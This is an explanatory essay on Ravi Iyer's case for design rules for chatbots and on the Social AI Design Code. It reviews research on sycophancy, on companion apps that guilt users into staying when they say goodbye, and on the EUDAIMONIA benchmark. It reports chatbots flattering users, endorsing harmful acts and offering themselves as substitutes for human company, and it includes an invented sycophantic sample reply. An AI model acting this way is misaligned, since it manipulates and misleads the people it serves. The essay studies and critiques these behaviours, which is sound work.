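# Ravi Iyer on design rules for chatbots and AI companions

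## Why does Ravi Iyer want chatbots regulated by their design?

Ravi Iyer is a social psychologist and former data scientist at Meta. He is managing director of the Neely Center for Ethical Leadership and Decision Making at the University of Southern California (USC), which works on the ethics of technology. He has long argued for design-based regulation of social media, meaning rules on how a company builds a product and what the product does by default, rather than on which content it may carry. He now makes the same argument about chatbots, especially AI companions, which are chatbots sold or used as a friend, partner or confidant.

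Iyer mainly objects to engagement optimization, which means building a product so that people use it more often or for longer. He thinks it takes the form of pretended friendship and sycophancy in chatbots. Sycophancy is the tendency to flatter users or agree with them even when they are wrong. The Neely Center has turned his argument into a Social AI Design Code, a set of principles for how chatbots should behave socially.

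### What Iyer took from Meta

Iyer earned his doctorate at USC and has collaborated since 2007 with the psychologist Jonathan Haidt, whose research on moral psychology draws on a website that Iyer built. He joined Facebook to work on political polarization. He told Justin Hendrix (2023), in *A Design Code for Big Tech*, that about six months later the Wall Street Journal reported that the company was dropping that work, and he had to find other ways to work on the problem.

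Iyer started in content moderation, which involves finding and removing or restricting posts that break a platform's rules. His team at Meta counted how often people reported bullying and how often they saw posts that the company later took down as hate speech. The numbers fell to low levels, but he came to think this meant less than it seemed to. In *AI Safety Meet Trust & Safety with Ravi Iyer and David Sullivan*, a podcast interview for the legal-affairs outlet Lawfare (Frazier, Sullivan and Iyer, 2025), he attributed the success partly to Meta having written the definition itself: "it's easy to sort of remove the thing you define". People kept telling the company about harms that the definition missed. His example is a post that uses a crime by one member of a group to condemn the whole group. He calls this one of the most common ways of creating hatred, and such a post may be accurate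 in every detail. In his view, a longer policy does not help, because people disagree about what is harmful. When he later asked users whether their definitions of hate speech matched Meta's, often they did not.

Iyer last worked on the team that ran the core news feed. His guest post on Haidt's newsletter, *Why Haidt and Schmidt's Proposed Social Media Reforms Are Insufficient*, gives the evidence that seems to have convinced him. Meta removed some of the incentives that made political posts go viral, and then measured less bullying, misinformation and graphic content. This is an insider's summary, and he admits that "we didn't fix the problem", but it comes from a company that tried both moderation and design changes on the same users. He calls moderation a "dead end", though he doesn't mean it is worthless. Borrowing an image from the journalist Maria Ressa, he compares it to scooping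 a glass of water out of a dirty stream, cleaning it and pouring it back in.

The Neely Center's design code for social media, which had nine principles when Iyer described it in 2023, tries to prevent harm before it happens. Under privacy by default, an account starts out with protective settings to prevent unwanted contact, so that nobody has to investigate it afterwards. Under rate limits, a platform caps how many strangers a new and untrusted account can contact. A platform can do both without reading any messages, which is why Iyer calls the code "content neutral" in USC Marshall's *Neely Center Efforts Turn Design Codes into Policy*. This makes the code politically attractive, because nobody has to trust a company or a government to define harm. Iyer compares it with building codes, since society blames a builder for using flammable materials but not for everything that happens in the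 building.

The claim of neutrality holds up well for those two rules, but less well for some of the others. Iyer also mentions excluding whole classes of content that a platform cannot moderate well, and the code asks platforms to optimize for quality "especially for important conversations". Someone has to choose those classes and decide which conversations are important.

Chatbots make the difficulty worse. On a social network, users write the posts and the company builds the system that distributes them, so a regulator can govern distribution without governing the posts. With a chatbot, the company's own product generates the text. A rule against flattery can be politically neutral and apply to every topic, but it still governs the content of that text.

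### The argument about chatbots

Iyer says companies will try to get people to use both social media and chatbots more, and that the harms are side effects of those efforts. On social media, the side effects were contact with risky strangers and posts that people did not want to see. For chatbots, he gives the example of a friend who asked for some spreadsheet formulas. The chatbot told the friend what a great question it was, which the friend found cloying. Iyer reads the compliment as a way to get people to use the product more.

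Iyer sees simulated friendship the same way, drawing on his training in psychology. Psychologists know how to create intimacy in a laboratory, using techniques such as telling someone how much you like them and sharing stories about yourself. He says chatbots have learned to do those things.

Most users came to chatbots to learn something or get something done, and Iyer accepts that research shows benefits from such uses. He thinks few were looking for a companion, but the product may drift towards companionship anyway because the company wants people to use it more. So he wants regulation to build "a wall", which social media never had, to keep chatbots in the "realm of utility". Users could still ask for companionship, since he objects to a product that pushes friendship on him "unless I ask you". He is stricter about children, and thinks lawmakers could reasonably draw a line for them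 now.

When Frazier asked what he would tell Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, Iyer said the "original sin" of social media was the belief that more use always makes a product more valuable, even though people say in surveys that they already use these products too much. He argued that a company that depends on advertising, or on a feed of AI-generated video, will keep making decisions that hurt users, such as making its chatbot a little more flattering or finding "some other new trick" that he has not yet defined. His advice to Altman was to let people learn what they came to learn and then leave. David Sullivan, who runs an industry partnership on online safety, agreed with the advice but worried that legislators would turn it into a checklist.

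Iyer's own reasoning partly supports Sullivan's worry. If the business goal is the source of the harm, banning particular tricks deals with individual problems and leaves the source in place. Iyer replies that we can know something without knowing everything, and that psychologists can already name some of the patterns.

Frazier, a legal scholar at the University of Texas, objected that it would be improper to treat AI companions as if they were AI in general, since OpenAI's own usage research put companionship at 1.9% of use cases. Iyer answered that 1.9% of 700 million is a lot of people. That would be about 13 million, but he treated a share of uses as a share of users, so the actual number could be much smaller or larger. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, reports a published OpenAI estimate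 that does count people: 0.15% of users showed "potentially heightened levels of emotional attachment." With 800 million users, that is 1.2 million people, which is far below 13 million but still supports Iyer's point that a small percentage can matter.

A bigger problem for both sides of the exchange is that the 1.9% figure does not measure what Iyer is complaining about. His friend's question would count as technical help, even with the compliment. If the problem is drift, the other 98% of uses are the place to look for it. Virginia Division of Legislative Services' *2026 AI Chatbots Report* (2026) similarly finds no meaningful policy distinction between "AI companions" and chatbots that people happen to use for companionship, since the risks come from the underlying technology and the design features.

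### Does the pursuit of engagement cause the flattery?

Iyer infers that chatbots flatter people to increase use, because flattery has that effect and companies want it. But flattery can also result from training without that motive. Developers refine a language model through reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, reward signals score them, and the training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. Some of those signals come from people's ratings. People tend to rate agreeable answers well, so the model becomes more agreeable, and this can happen even if nobody at the company has considered how long people spend using the chatbot. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* similarly defines sycophancy as a model's pursuit of human approval, sometimes by exploiting raters' quirks without improving its answers.

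Iyer told Frazier that models may hold back negative feedback because companies train them on the answers people say they prefer. In a remark to Forbes, reprinted by Fast (2025) in *Neely Ethics and Tech Update*, he blamed "perverse outcomes" on the bots' incentive to satisfy their users. But he tends to treat satisfying users and getting them to stay longer as the same aim, and they are different.

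The best-documented case is an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, which OpenAI finished releasing on April 25, 2025. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them into impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. The company believes that this and other changes, which had each looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main reward signal that had limited sycophancy. The update did well in automated evaluations and in A/B tests, in which a small number of users tried it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release check specifically for sycophancy and went ahead. It began withdrawing the update on April 28.

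Hill and Valentino-DeVries, who with their Times colleagues interviewed more than 40 current and former employees, report that return visits played a part alongside ratings. OpenAI's account mentions this only as "usage patterns" among its test metrics. Engineers had built many candidate versions of the update. One stood out in A/B tests because users preferred its answers and, according to four employees, were more likely to come back to it daily. The company released it even though the team in charge of ChatGPT's tone objected that it was too quick to validate people and to prolong the conversation. By then, the rate at which people returned had become an important measure for the product team.

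Both explanations seem to be true, at different stages. Ratings helped produce the flattery during training. The company then chose that version partly because of figures that included whether users returned daily, even though some people had noticed the flattery. Iyer's account of that choice is well supported, but the evidence favours ratings as the explanation for how the flattery got into the model.

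A law that only banned companies from trying to make people use chatbots for longer would not address sycophancy driven by ratings. A rule about the behaviour itself would apply whatever the cause, so even someone who doubts Iyer's explanation of the cause has a reason to prefer his remedy.

Without a law, pressure from customers solved this problem for only a few days. ChatGPT's most vocal users hated the April update and said so at once, but OpenAI went back to a March version that Altman had also described as too sycophantic. When GPT-5 arrived in August and validated people less, some users complained that it was cold. In October the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer version was not connecting with users, and linked to a memo whose goals included 5% more daily active users by the end of the year. A company spokeswoman said that OpenAI tracks whether people return because it shows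 that ChatGPT is "useful enough to come back to". Usefulness is one reason people return, but OpenAI can't tell from the return rate alone whether they return for that reason or another.

### What the experiments found

Researchers can test whether flattery brings people back. Earlier work on sycophancy mostly measured whether a model agrees with a false statement. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, published in Science, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured a broader "social sycophancy", in which a model affirms the user's actions, perspectives or self-image. For example, when someone writes that they think they did something wrong, the model flatters them by disagreeing and saying they did what was right for them.

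They tested 11 models from around mid-2025 on 11,587 prompts. On average, the models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. One set of prompts came from 2,000 posts on a Reddit forum whose members had voted that the poster was in the wrong. The models sided with the poster in 51% of those cases. Another set described harmful acts, such as forging a signature, and the models endorsed the act 47% of the time.

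Three experiments with 2,405 participants followed. In two of them, people imagined themselves in a dilemma and read either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic reply. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives in an eight-turn live chat. The sycophantic replies raised people's ratings of how far they were in the right by about 62% and 43% in the imagined dilemmas and 25% in the live chat. Willingness to apologize or repair things fell by 28%, 21% and 10% respectively. People also rated themselves about 13% more likely to return to the sycophantic adviser with similar questions, which is the key result for Iyer's argument. They stated this intention after a single exchange, and nobody tracked whether they returned, but the result is consistent with the A/B tests at OpenAI.

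Another result from Cheng and colleagues fits Iyer's argument less well. In one experiment they also varied the tone of the replies, making some warm and human and others neutral and machine-like. Tone made no significant difference to how people judged themselves or to their willingness to make amends. Iyer treats flattery and simulated friendship as the same kind of trick, but in this experiment only flattery affected people's judgment. However, reading one warm reply about an imaginary quarrel is very different from spending months with an AI companion.

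The most direct evidence on companion apps concerns how they respond when a user says goodbye. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) tested six apps with 200 conversations each. GPT-4o played the user, chatted for four exchanges and then sent a goodbye such as "I think I'll log off now". Two of the researchers checked the replies by hand for attempts to make the user feel guilty ("You're leaving already?"), hints of something the user would miss, expressions of neediness, and role-played restraint, in which the character grabs the user's arm. Across five of the apps, 37.4% of replies used at least one such tactic. The rate was 59% for PolyBuzz, 57% for Talkie, 31% for Replika, 26.5% for Character.ai and 13.5% for Chai. The sixth app, Flourish, which focuses on wellness and belongs to a public benefit corporation, produced no such replies.

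To test the tactics, the team had 1,161 American adults chat for 15 minutes with a companion the team had built on GPT-4, then told them to say goodbye. People sent 0.23 further messages on average when the companion replied with a polite farewell, and 3.60 when it replied "before you go, I want to say one more thing". The paper's claim of "up to 14×" more engagement appears to rest on that message count; the time people stayed rose about sixfold, from 16 seconds to 98. All five tactics produced more engagement than the polite farewell. People stayed out of curiosity or anger, and enjoyment played no significant part. In a sample of the conversations that continued, three quarters of the participants said again that they wanted to leave.

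People stay without enjoying it, which is good evidence for Iyer's claim that people can use a product heavily without getting much value from it. It is weaker evidence about what companies intend. De Freitas and colleagues take the contrast with Flourish as a sign that design intent shapes the replies, but Flourish is a single app that differs from the others in several ways. The other five don't follow a clear pattern either, since Chai had the lowest rate among them even though it carries advertising. On Character.ai, users create the characters, so some of the clinginess may come from whoever wrote the character. A further experiment found that the same tactics made people more inclined to quit the app and speak badly of it, so a company that optimized for long-term use might well remove them.

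### Harmful compared with what?

Ben Tappin, in *Are AI Chatbots Harmful or Beneficial?*, accepts the results in Science but disputes what people conclude from them. An effect is a difference from some alternative, and Tappin thinks the study's alternatives were odd. In one experiment, the researchers instructed the non-sycophantic AI to regard the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". The human baseline came from advice columnists and strangers on Reddit. Someone who has fallen out with a sister would more likely talk to a spouse or a friend, who might take their side as readily as any chatbot. The study therefore cannot show that people are worse off with sycophantic chatbots than without them.

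The objection to that broad claim seems right, but it is much weaker against a rule that bans flattery. Such a rule decides which of two chatbots people will use, so the relevant comparison is between one chatbot and another, and Tappin agrees that the study is well designed to measure that. The objection does affect the size of the benefit, which the reported effects probably overstate. A sensible rule would produce a chatbot somewhere between one that flatters its users and one that condemns them, and the experiments had no neutral condition, partly because people often took "neutral" replies as quiet approval.

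Tappin's point is stronger against the wall, because a wall takes away one use of chatbots and people will do something else with that time. In one experiment that Tappin describes, 15 minutes with GPT-3 reduced loneliness about as much as 15 minutes with an anonymous stranger online, while watching YouTube or sitting alone with one's thoughts didn't reduce it. Nobody in that research spent the 15 minutes with friends or family, so it doesn't show how a chatbot compares with the company people might otherwise keep. A strict wall could leave a lonely person worse off if they would watch YouTube instead.

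Iyer's exception for people who ask for a companion answers most of this for adults. He wants a stricter rule for children, and what they would do instead is still an open question. The mean age of participants was 38 in the Science experiments and 42 among those who said goodbye to De Freitas's chatbot.

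## What does the Social AI Design Code require, and on what grounds?

In April 2025 Fast, who directs the Neely Center, wrote that the center was still working on the Social AI Design Code with partners. *EUDAIMONIA* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), which Iyer and Fast co-authored, prints the code in full. The code covers general assistants and AI therapists as well as AI companions, which makes sense if people who start using a chatbot for practical help can gradually come to use it for companionship.

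### Three principles

The code starts from the principle that a chatbot should be upfront and consistent about not being human. The chatbot must say so when asked, and it must drop any character it is playing when the user shows signs of depending on it. It should avoid slang, imitations of hesitant speech and phrases such as "we humans". It shouldn't start using human-like channels, such as voice calls or surprise messages, unless an informed adult has explicitly asked for them.

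Under the second principle, a chatbot should protect intimacy between people. It shouldn't invent a personal history or express feelings or beliefs of its own, whether directly, through its tone or in romantic language. It may praise and agree with the user only as far as a polite person would, so it has to challenge a false premise. When the user is lonely or has fallen out with someone, it should encourage human relationships and not offer itself as a substitute. The ban on expressing beliefs presumably covers personal convictions and not facts, since a chatbot can hardly correct anyone without asserting something.

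The third principle concerns features that extend use beyond what is useful. It rules out engagement hooks, which are anything a chatbot says or does to prolong a conversation or bring the user back beyond what the user asked for. Examples are cliffhangers, promises to be always available and more warmth than the request called for. Companies should also avoid excessive notifications and unpredictable rewards, and let users set time limits.

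Huang and colleagues describe every requirement as a default that an informed adult may override, for instance by asking for role-play, but only four of the code's ten requirements have a stated exception. An exception would be odd in the rule about breaking character, which is meant to stop role-play from misleading a dependent user. The code also doesn't specify what counts as asking. Someone who downloads an app advertised as a virtual partner has arguably already asked for one. If downloading the app counts, the rules on feelings and backstories would hardly affect companion apps.

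### An invented example

Suppose a user writes: "My flatmates went out without me again. You're the only one who gets me, so I'm done trying with them." A chatbot might reply: "Aww, that breaks my heart. I felt the same when I first moved away from home. You're an amazing person and they obviously don't care about you. You don't need them when you have me. I'm always here, and tomorrow I'll tell you what got me through it."

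A reply that follows the code might be: "Being left out by the people you live with sounds painful. I'm an AI, so I can't know you as a friend could, and I've only heard your side. They may have thought you were busy. You could tell one of them that you'd like to come next time. If tonight is hard, calling someone you trust may help."

| First reply | Requirement it breaks | Second reply |
|---|---|---|
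| "Aww" | Avoid imitating human speech | Uses plain wording |
| "that breaks my heart" | Don't express feelings | Calls the situation painful without claiming to feel pain |
| "when I first moved away from home" | Don't invent a personal history | Has no backstory |
| "You're an amazing person" | Don't flatter | Pays no compliment |
| "they obviously don't care about you" | Don't go along with doubtful claims | Offers another explanation |
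| "You don't need them when you have me" | Encourage human relationships | Suggests talking to a flatmate or calling someone |
| "I'm always here, and tomorrow I'll tell you" | Don't use engagement hooks | Stops after the advice |
| No mention of being an AI | Be open about this when the user shows dependence | "I'm an AI" |

The second reply is still sympathetic. Huang and colleagues use an AI model to judge replies, and they instruct it to allow "that sounds frustrating" and "I'd be happy to help", because neither claims an inner experience. They are stricter about goodbyes, and count "Feel free to reach out anytime", which a polite shop assistant might say, as an engagement hook unless it relates to a concrete task.

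### How the team made the code

In two listening sessions, the team asked more than 30 practising and academic psychologists which patterns of interaction worried them most. It then discussed the results with trust-and-safety staff at several leading AI labs, who described failures they had seen in released products and helped refine the requirements. It also worked with attorneys involved in lawsuits over chatbots, including some at the Tech Justice Law Project. The team matched each principle to published research.

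This is a sensible way to collect possible harms, but it can't show how common they are, and psychologists asked about their worries are unlikely to list benefits. The attorneys also have a stake in the result. In January 2026 Fast wrote that the center's work informs state attorneys general and the same legal organization in their cases against technology companies. Huang and colleagues disclose the attorneys' involvement, but that involvement means the resemblance between the code and the lawsuits is not independent confirmation of either.

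### The grounds for the code

Some of the evidence comes from the lawsuits, which concern young people who died by suicide or became involved in sexual relationships with chatbots. Huang and colleagues accept that these cases are too few to establish the risk statistically, but argue that companies commonly recall other consumer products after only a few deaths linked to the design. The comparison works best when an inspector can find the fault, as with a cot that traps a baby's head. A suicide usually has several causes, and the complaints contain allegations, not court findings. The cases can still justify precautions with few drawbacks, such as requiring a chatbot to disclose that it is a machine. Because the cases involve young users, they are weaker grounds for deciding how an adult's chatbot should behave by default.

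The argument from psychology is more detailed. Research on human relationships has identified several behaviours that make people like each other, and the code restricts each of them:

- Self-disclosure: people tend to like someone who confides in them, so a chatbot may not invent a personal history.
- Reciprocated emotion: people like those who seem to like them, so it may not express feelings for the user.
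- Agreement: people like those who share their attitudes, so it may not defer to the user on doubtful claims.
- Flattery: people interpret compliments about themselves generously, so it may not hand out unearned praise.

Friendships between people normally grow through these behaviours, which carry information because someone who confides in you takes a risk, and someone who likes you may turn up when you need help. A chatbot can produce the same signals when neither is true. As with sycophancy, training on users' ratings can encourage this. Knowing that a compliment is insincere may not protect the user, since one study that Iyer and his co-authors cite elsewhere is titled *Insincere flattery actually works*.

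More than a dozen academic psychologists confirmed these links for the team. But the links are between behaviour and liking among humans. The case for the code also requires that the same behaviour from a machine creates attachment, and that the attachment does harm. In *Harmful Traits of AI Companions*, Knox, Bradford and colleagues (2025) independently proposed similar ways that the design of companions could lead to harm. They call their account largely speculative and offer each link as a hypothesis to test.

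An example from Knox and colleagues also raises a doubt about the first principle. Huang and colleagues reason that a user who believes a chatbot is sentient may become attached to it, and may then follow its advice or put it before other people. But Knox and colleagues quote a user of the companion app Replika who wrote "I know this is an AI" and still worried about what would happen to it if their conversations ended. This user became attached without the false belief that disclosure can correct.

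*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a trial by a team from MIT and OpenAI, partly tests whether an emotionally expressive chatbot creates more dependence. The team randomly assigned 981 people to type to ChatGPT, talk to it with a neutral voice, or talk to it with a voice instructed to be more emotionally engaging, for at least five minutes a day over four weeks. People used the engaging voice for an average of 6.2 minutes a day, compared with 5.6 for the neutral voice and 4.4 for text. This fits Iyer's claim that simulated warmth increases use. For a given amount of use, however, people with either voice reported less emotional dependence than those who typed. Among heavier users, it was the neutral voice that was associated with less socializing and more problematic use than text.

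That isn't what you would expect from the code's reasoning. The trial was short and most people used the chatbot for only a few minutes a day, so it doesn't settle the question for someone who spends hours with a companion. Even so, the code's restrictions on emotional tone have weaker support than its restrictions on flattery and deference, which the experiments by Cheng and colleagues directly support.

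The remaining ground is public concern. Huang and colleagues note that young people learn about social interaction from their peers, and that an artificial peer may not do important things human peers do, such as give negative feedback. Legislators in New York and Nebraska have introduced bills that reflect this concern. It can be a good reason to legislate, since a society may decide what companions it wants for its children without waiting for trial results. But concern isn't evidence of harm, and Huang and colleagues seem to accept this. They suggest that readers who don't share the concern can still use the measurements to inform the debate.

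Huang and colleagues call behaviours that break the code precursors of harm. They don't claim that a single such reply harms anyone, and they say that measuring harm would require observing users over time. This is reasonable for a design rule, just as a building inspector can require a handrail without showing that its absence has hurt someone. But the inspector can rely on a record of falls in other buildings, and the code has no equivalent comparison between people whose chatbot follows it and people whose chatbot doesn't.

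### Would lonely people lose out?

The strongest objection to the code is that warmth from a chatbot does some people good. A short chat can relieve loneliness, as in the experiment Tappin describes, and De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues (2024) found in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* that the relief continued over a week of use. They then compared an empathetic companion with an assistant that showed no empathy and a more basic chatbot, and found that the companion worked mainly because it made people feel heard. *Artificial Intimacy*, from After Babel, describes a study in which lonely college students credited their chatbot companions with preventing suicidal thoughts.

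Human company may still be better when people can get it. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) cites a study in which texting daily with a randomly assigned peer reduced loneliness more than texting with an AI companion. The peers had met briefly in person first, which may have helped. The review also cites a six-week study in which college students who used a wellness companion ended with better well-being than those who had no app.

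The result about feeling heard matters most for the code, because a chatbot's claims of emotion might help people feel heard. The companion and the assistant differed in empathy as a whole, so the experiment doesn't show whether "that sounds painful" would work as well as "that breaks my heart". If it would, lonely users would lose very little under the code.

There is also evidence of harm. In the MIT and OpenAI trial, people who spent more time with the chatbot each day ended up lonelier, socialized less and depended on it more. Loneliness fell slightly across the whole group, but everyone used a chatbot, so Fang and colleagues could not tell whether the chatbot was responsible. They also did not assign people to heavy or light use, so the link between heavy use and loneliness may arise because lonely people talk to chatbots more. Jason Phang, an OpenAI researcher who worked on the study,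 said in Platformer's *How chatbots could spark the next big mental health crisis* that "These are correlations from a preliminary study". *Living with AI Companions* (2026) also reports that sustained companionship predicts less contact with people and, through that, lower well-being.

A newer experiment gives better causal evidence, but about a different kind of use. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 625 regular ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day, and blocked their access. The two-week group became about a tenth of a standard deviation less lonely than the one-day group and saw more people in person. The difference in loneliness remained two weeks after they regained access. Heavy daily users benefited no more than light users, which somewhat supports the idea that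 heavy use is partly a symptom of loneliness.

These people mostly weren't looking for company. About 84% said they used ChatGPT most often for productivity, and relationships or personal reflection made up only 3.2% of the conversations the team collected. During the break, some asked friends, family or colleagues questions they would otherwise have put to AI. This is awkward for Iyer, who wants to keep chatbots in the "realm of utility", because it suggests that useful answers also displace human contact, even if a chatbot follows the code perfectly. The effect was small, though, and giving up AI didn't significantly improve people's mood or broader well-being. Everyone in the study had agreed to give up AI for $40 a week, so it probably missed people who feel they can't do without it.

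The adult override answers part of the objection, because an adult who wants a companion can still ask for one. But a default mostly affects people who never ask. De Freitas and colleagues found that people underestimate how much a companion would relieve their loneliness, so some who would benefit won't think to request one.

The override can also remove protection from people who need it. In their instructions, Huang and colleagues excuse a chatbot that presents itself as a replacement for human company if the user has asked for a companion or confidant. Lonely people are especially likely to make that request. The duty to break character when a user shows dependence could limit the damage, but only if it still applies after the user has asked for role-play.

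### Why children are a separate case

Before the center finished the code, Iyer and Fast had already helped write a stricter proposal for children, the policy brief *Designing AI to Help Children Flourish* (Ivey, Teubner and colleagues, 2025). It calls on the G20 countries to create a task force on AI and child well-being, which would develop a technical standard for chatbots, with compliance tests and independent auditors. The brief recommends that if companies won't adopt such measures voluntarily, policymakers should enforce parental controls and strict age requirements and clarify who is liable for harm.

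The code repeats several of the brief's suggested requirements, including the bans on personal stories, expressing feelings for the user and excessive notifications. Other requirements in the code go further. A chatbot for children should have no human-like voice and say nothing seductive or sexual. Companies should restrict use according to a child's stage of development, give parents controls and get their consent before collecting data from anyone under 18. If a child seems distressed, the chatbot should warn that it is an experimental product and suggest help offline. The brief has no exception for role-play.

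Ivey and colleagues justify the difference by how children develop. Children acquire impulse control gradually, and adolescents are especially sensitive to social validation, so flattery may affect them more and they may find it harder to stop chatting. They are also still learning how relationships work. The brief quotes Sherry Turkle, who studies children's interactions with machines at MIT. She fears that companionship without the demands of friendship may hinder children's capacity for empathy. Iyer has similarly argued, about social media, that "online spaces need to be designed differently for children". An override for informed adults also makes little sense for someone who can't yet judge what they are agreeing to.

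These are good reasons to expect children to be more vulnerable, but they come from general research on development, not from measurements of how chatbots affect children. After Babel notes that most studies of emotional support from chatbots have involved adults, and that researchers still know very little about how children respond. Ivey and colleagues would therefore require companies to prove that chatbots benefit young people before deploying them widely.

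That is a much heavier demand than anything in the code, which regulates how a chatbot behaves but doesn't keep it off the market. It seems reasonable for a product sold as a ten-year-old's friend. It is harder to apply to a general assistant that the same child uses for homework, because the benefits and risks come in the same product. A company would also need to test the product with some children to prove a benefit, which the word "widespread" seems to allow.

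A more practical problem with parental controls is that many parents don't know their teenagers use chatbots. The brief cites a report that more than half of American teenagers use them, and that only 37% of those teenagers' parents knew. This is partly why young users' own accounts will matter. Ivey and colleagues want companies to support outside surveys of young people and their parents, and to publish the results. They suggest asking whether the user confides in the AI more than in people, and whether suddenly losing it would feel like a significant emotional loss.

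## What do the tests and surveys show?

EUDAIMONIA, a benchmark Iyer co-wrote, tests whether language models follow the Social AI Design Code. Iyer and his colleagues also ask people about their good and bad experiences with social media and AI tools in repeated surveys called the Neely Indices.

### How EUDAIMONIA works

The benchmark has 969 messages that each open a conversation, and 3,147 checks. A check is a yes-or-no question about whether the reply to one message breaks one rule, for example by flattering the user. A model's violation rate is the share of checks it fails.

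Huang and colleagues took the messages from WildChat, a public collection of about 3.2 million ChatGPT conversations whose users had agreed to share them in return for free access. They wanted ordinary chat, so they used AI models to filter out coding, homework, role-play and similar requests. The first filter left about 561,000 English conversations. They then used three increasingly capable models to search for opening replies in which ChatGPT had broken the code. This left 1,047 candidates, and removing duplicates and mislabelled messages cut these to 322.

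The team then had three older models (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4) answer each message. Whenever one of them broke a rule, that rule became a check for that message. For example, if GPT-4o had flattered the user in response to the invented message about the flatmates, and Gemini had claimed to be heartbroken, that message would have a check for flattery and a check for expressing emotion.

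To cover more situations, the team had newer models rewrite messages that had narrowly missed selection. The rewrites kept the topic and tone but made a violation more likely. The team included a rewrite only if an older model's reply to it broke the intended rule and an AI judge didn't rank the rewrite as the least human-sounding of four messages. This added 647 messages and 2,187 checks, so about two thirds of the benchmark comes from rewrites.

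Seven people tried to tell these rewrites from real messages and were right only 29% of the time, when guessing would have given 50%. Huang and colleagues conclude that the two are indistinguishable, but people apparently noticed a difference and mistook the rewrites for real messages. The rewriting doesn't seem to distort comparisons between models much, since models that do badly on the rewrites also do badly on the real messages (a correlation of 0.92).

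The team sends each message to a model once, without further instructions. Claude Opus 4.6 then judges the replies. For each check, it receives the message, the reply and a written description of the rule, and gives its reasoning and a verdict.

### What the models did

Grok-4.7, which xAI released in September 2026, has the lowest violation rate of the 26 models. It fails 13.8% of the checks (about 434 of 3,147), and 32.2% of its replies (about 312 of 969) break the code by failing at least one check. The percentage of replies is higher because each message has more than three checks on average, and a reply needs to fail only one to count.

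| Model | Checks failed, opening message | Messages with a failure | Checks failed, longer conversations | Conversations with a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-4.7 | 13.8% | 32.2% | 20.1% | 38.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 19.2% | 40.7% | 24.0% | 47.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 27.2% | 51.0% | 33.7% | 59.8% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 28.6% | 53.1% | 42.6% | 68.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 30.8% | 61.7% | 64.7% | 91.3% |
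| GPT-4o | 39.9% | 68.2% | 37.5% | 76.0% |

Grok-3, released 19 months before Grok-4.7, had the highest rate, at 67.3%. Huang and colleagues published the opening messages in May 2026, so xAI could have trained Grok-4.7 on them. But that can't explain the whole fall, because Grok-4.3 was already down to 37.6% in the May results, and Grok-4.7 also came first on the longer conversations, which the team has kept private. The scores don't show what xAI changed.

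Other companies improved less. Results for Anthropic's Claude Opus models hardly changed between February and September 2026, and the DeepSeek and Qwen models, which anyone can download, stayed at around 60%. More capable models don't always follow the code better. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra both beat Grok-4.7 on a broad index of capability but break the code more often.

Across the benchmark, the models most often fail by not telling users who treat them as a person that they are an AI (63% of those checks), offering themselves as a replacement for human relationships (63%) and flattering users (54%). Grok-4.7 still fails 53.1% of the disclosure checks, which make up only 6.6% of the benchmark but account for roughly a quarter of that model's failures. It fails about 11% of all other checks.

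The overall rate depends heavily on how many checks each rule has. Imitating human speech, with slang or an "Oh!", accounts for 18.3% of the checks, and replacing human relationships for 4.9%. A company could lower its overall rate quite a lot by making its model sound more formal. All four models from September 2026 improved on human-like speech, by 10 to 35 percentage points. Few people would consider saying "gonna" as serious as telling a lonely user to give up on friends, so the scores for individual rules are more informative than the overall rate.

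Letting Claude Opus 4.6 reason at length before answering made almost no difference. It failed 30.8% of the checks without extended thinking and 30.9% with the largest allowance, and its disclosure of being an AI got slightly worse. Huang and colleagues infer that the failures come from how companies train models to behave socially rather than from a lack of ability, which fits Iyer's view that these are design choices. But they varied the thinking allowance for only one model, and the smaller Qwen models generally did better as their size increased, so ability probably plays some part.

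### Longer conversations

The team also collected 229 WildChat conversations of two to five turns in which ChatGPT's first reply broke no rules but a later one did. Sixteen models each wrote a reply at every turn, with ChatGPT's original replies kept for the earlier turns. Most models failed a larger share of checks than they had on opening messages. Claude Opus 4.6 did much worse, mainly because it flattered users and imitated human speech far more.

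Part of the increase comes from the scoring. A model fails a check if any of its replies breaks the rule, so a longer conversation gives it more chances to fail. In an experiment that provides better evidence, an AI model played the user and continued 90 of the benchmark's conversations for three more exchanges with each of three older models. When the first reply had followed a rule, the model later broke it at least once in 45.9% of cases. The rate of violations in these cases rose from 25.6% in the second reply to 31.5% in the fourth. When the first reply had broken the rule, the rate stayed near 68%.

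A first reply without problems therefore doesn't guarantee that later replies will be free of them. Even five turns is very short compared with the months over which someone might come to depend on a chatbot.

### What the violation rate means

The benchmark includes a check only if an older model failed it, so Grok's 13.8% reflects known trouble spots and is not the share of its everyday replies that break the code. In WildChat, the filters found about two candidate violations per thousand casual conversations. They will have missed some, but the result suggests that clear violations are much rarer in ordinary chat.

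The selection can also make a new model look better than it is. If a new model answers the flatmate message by inventing a childhood, which no older model did, it passes because that message has no check for invented histories. A benchmark built from old models' failures is poorly suited to catching the new tricks that Iyer worries about.

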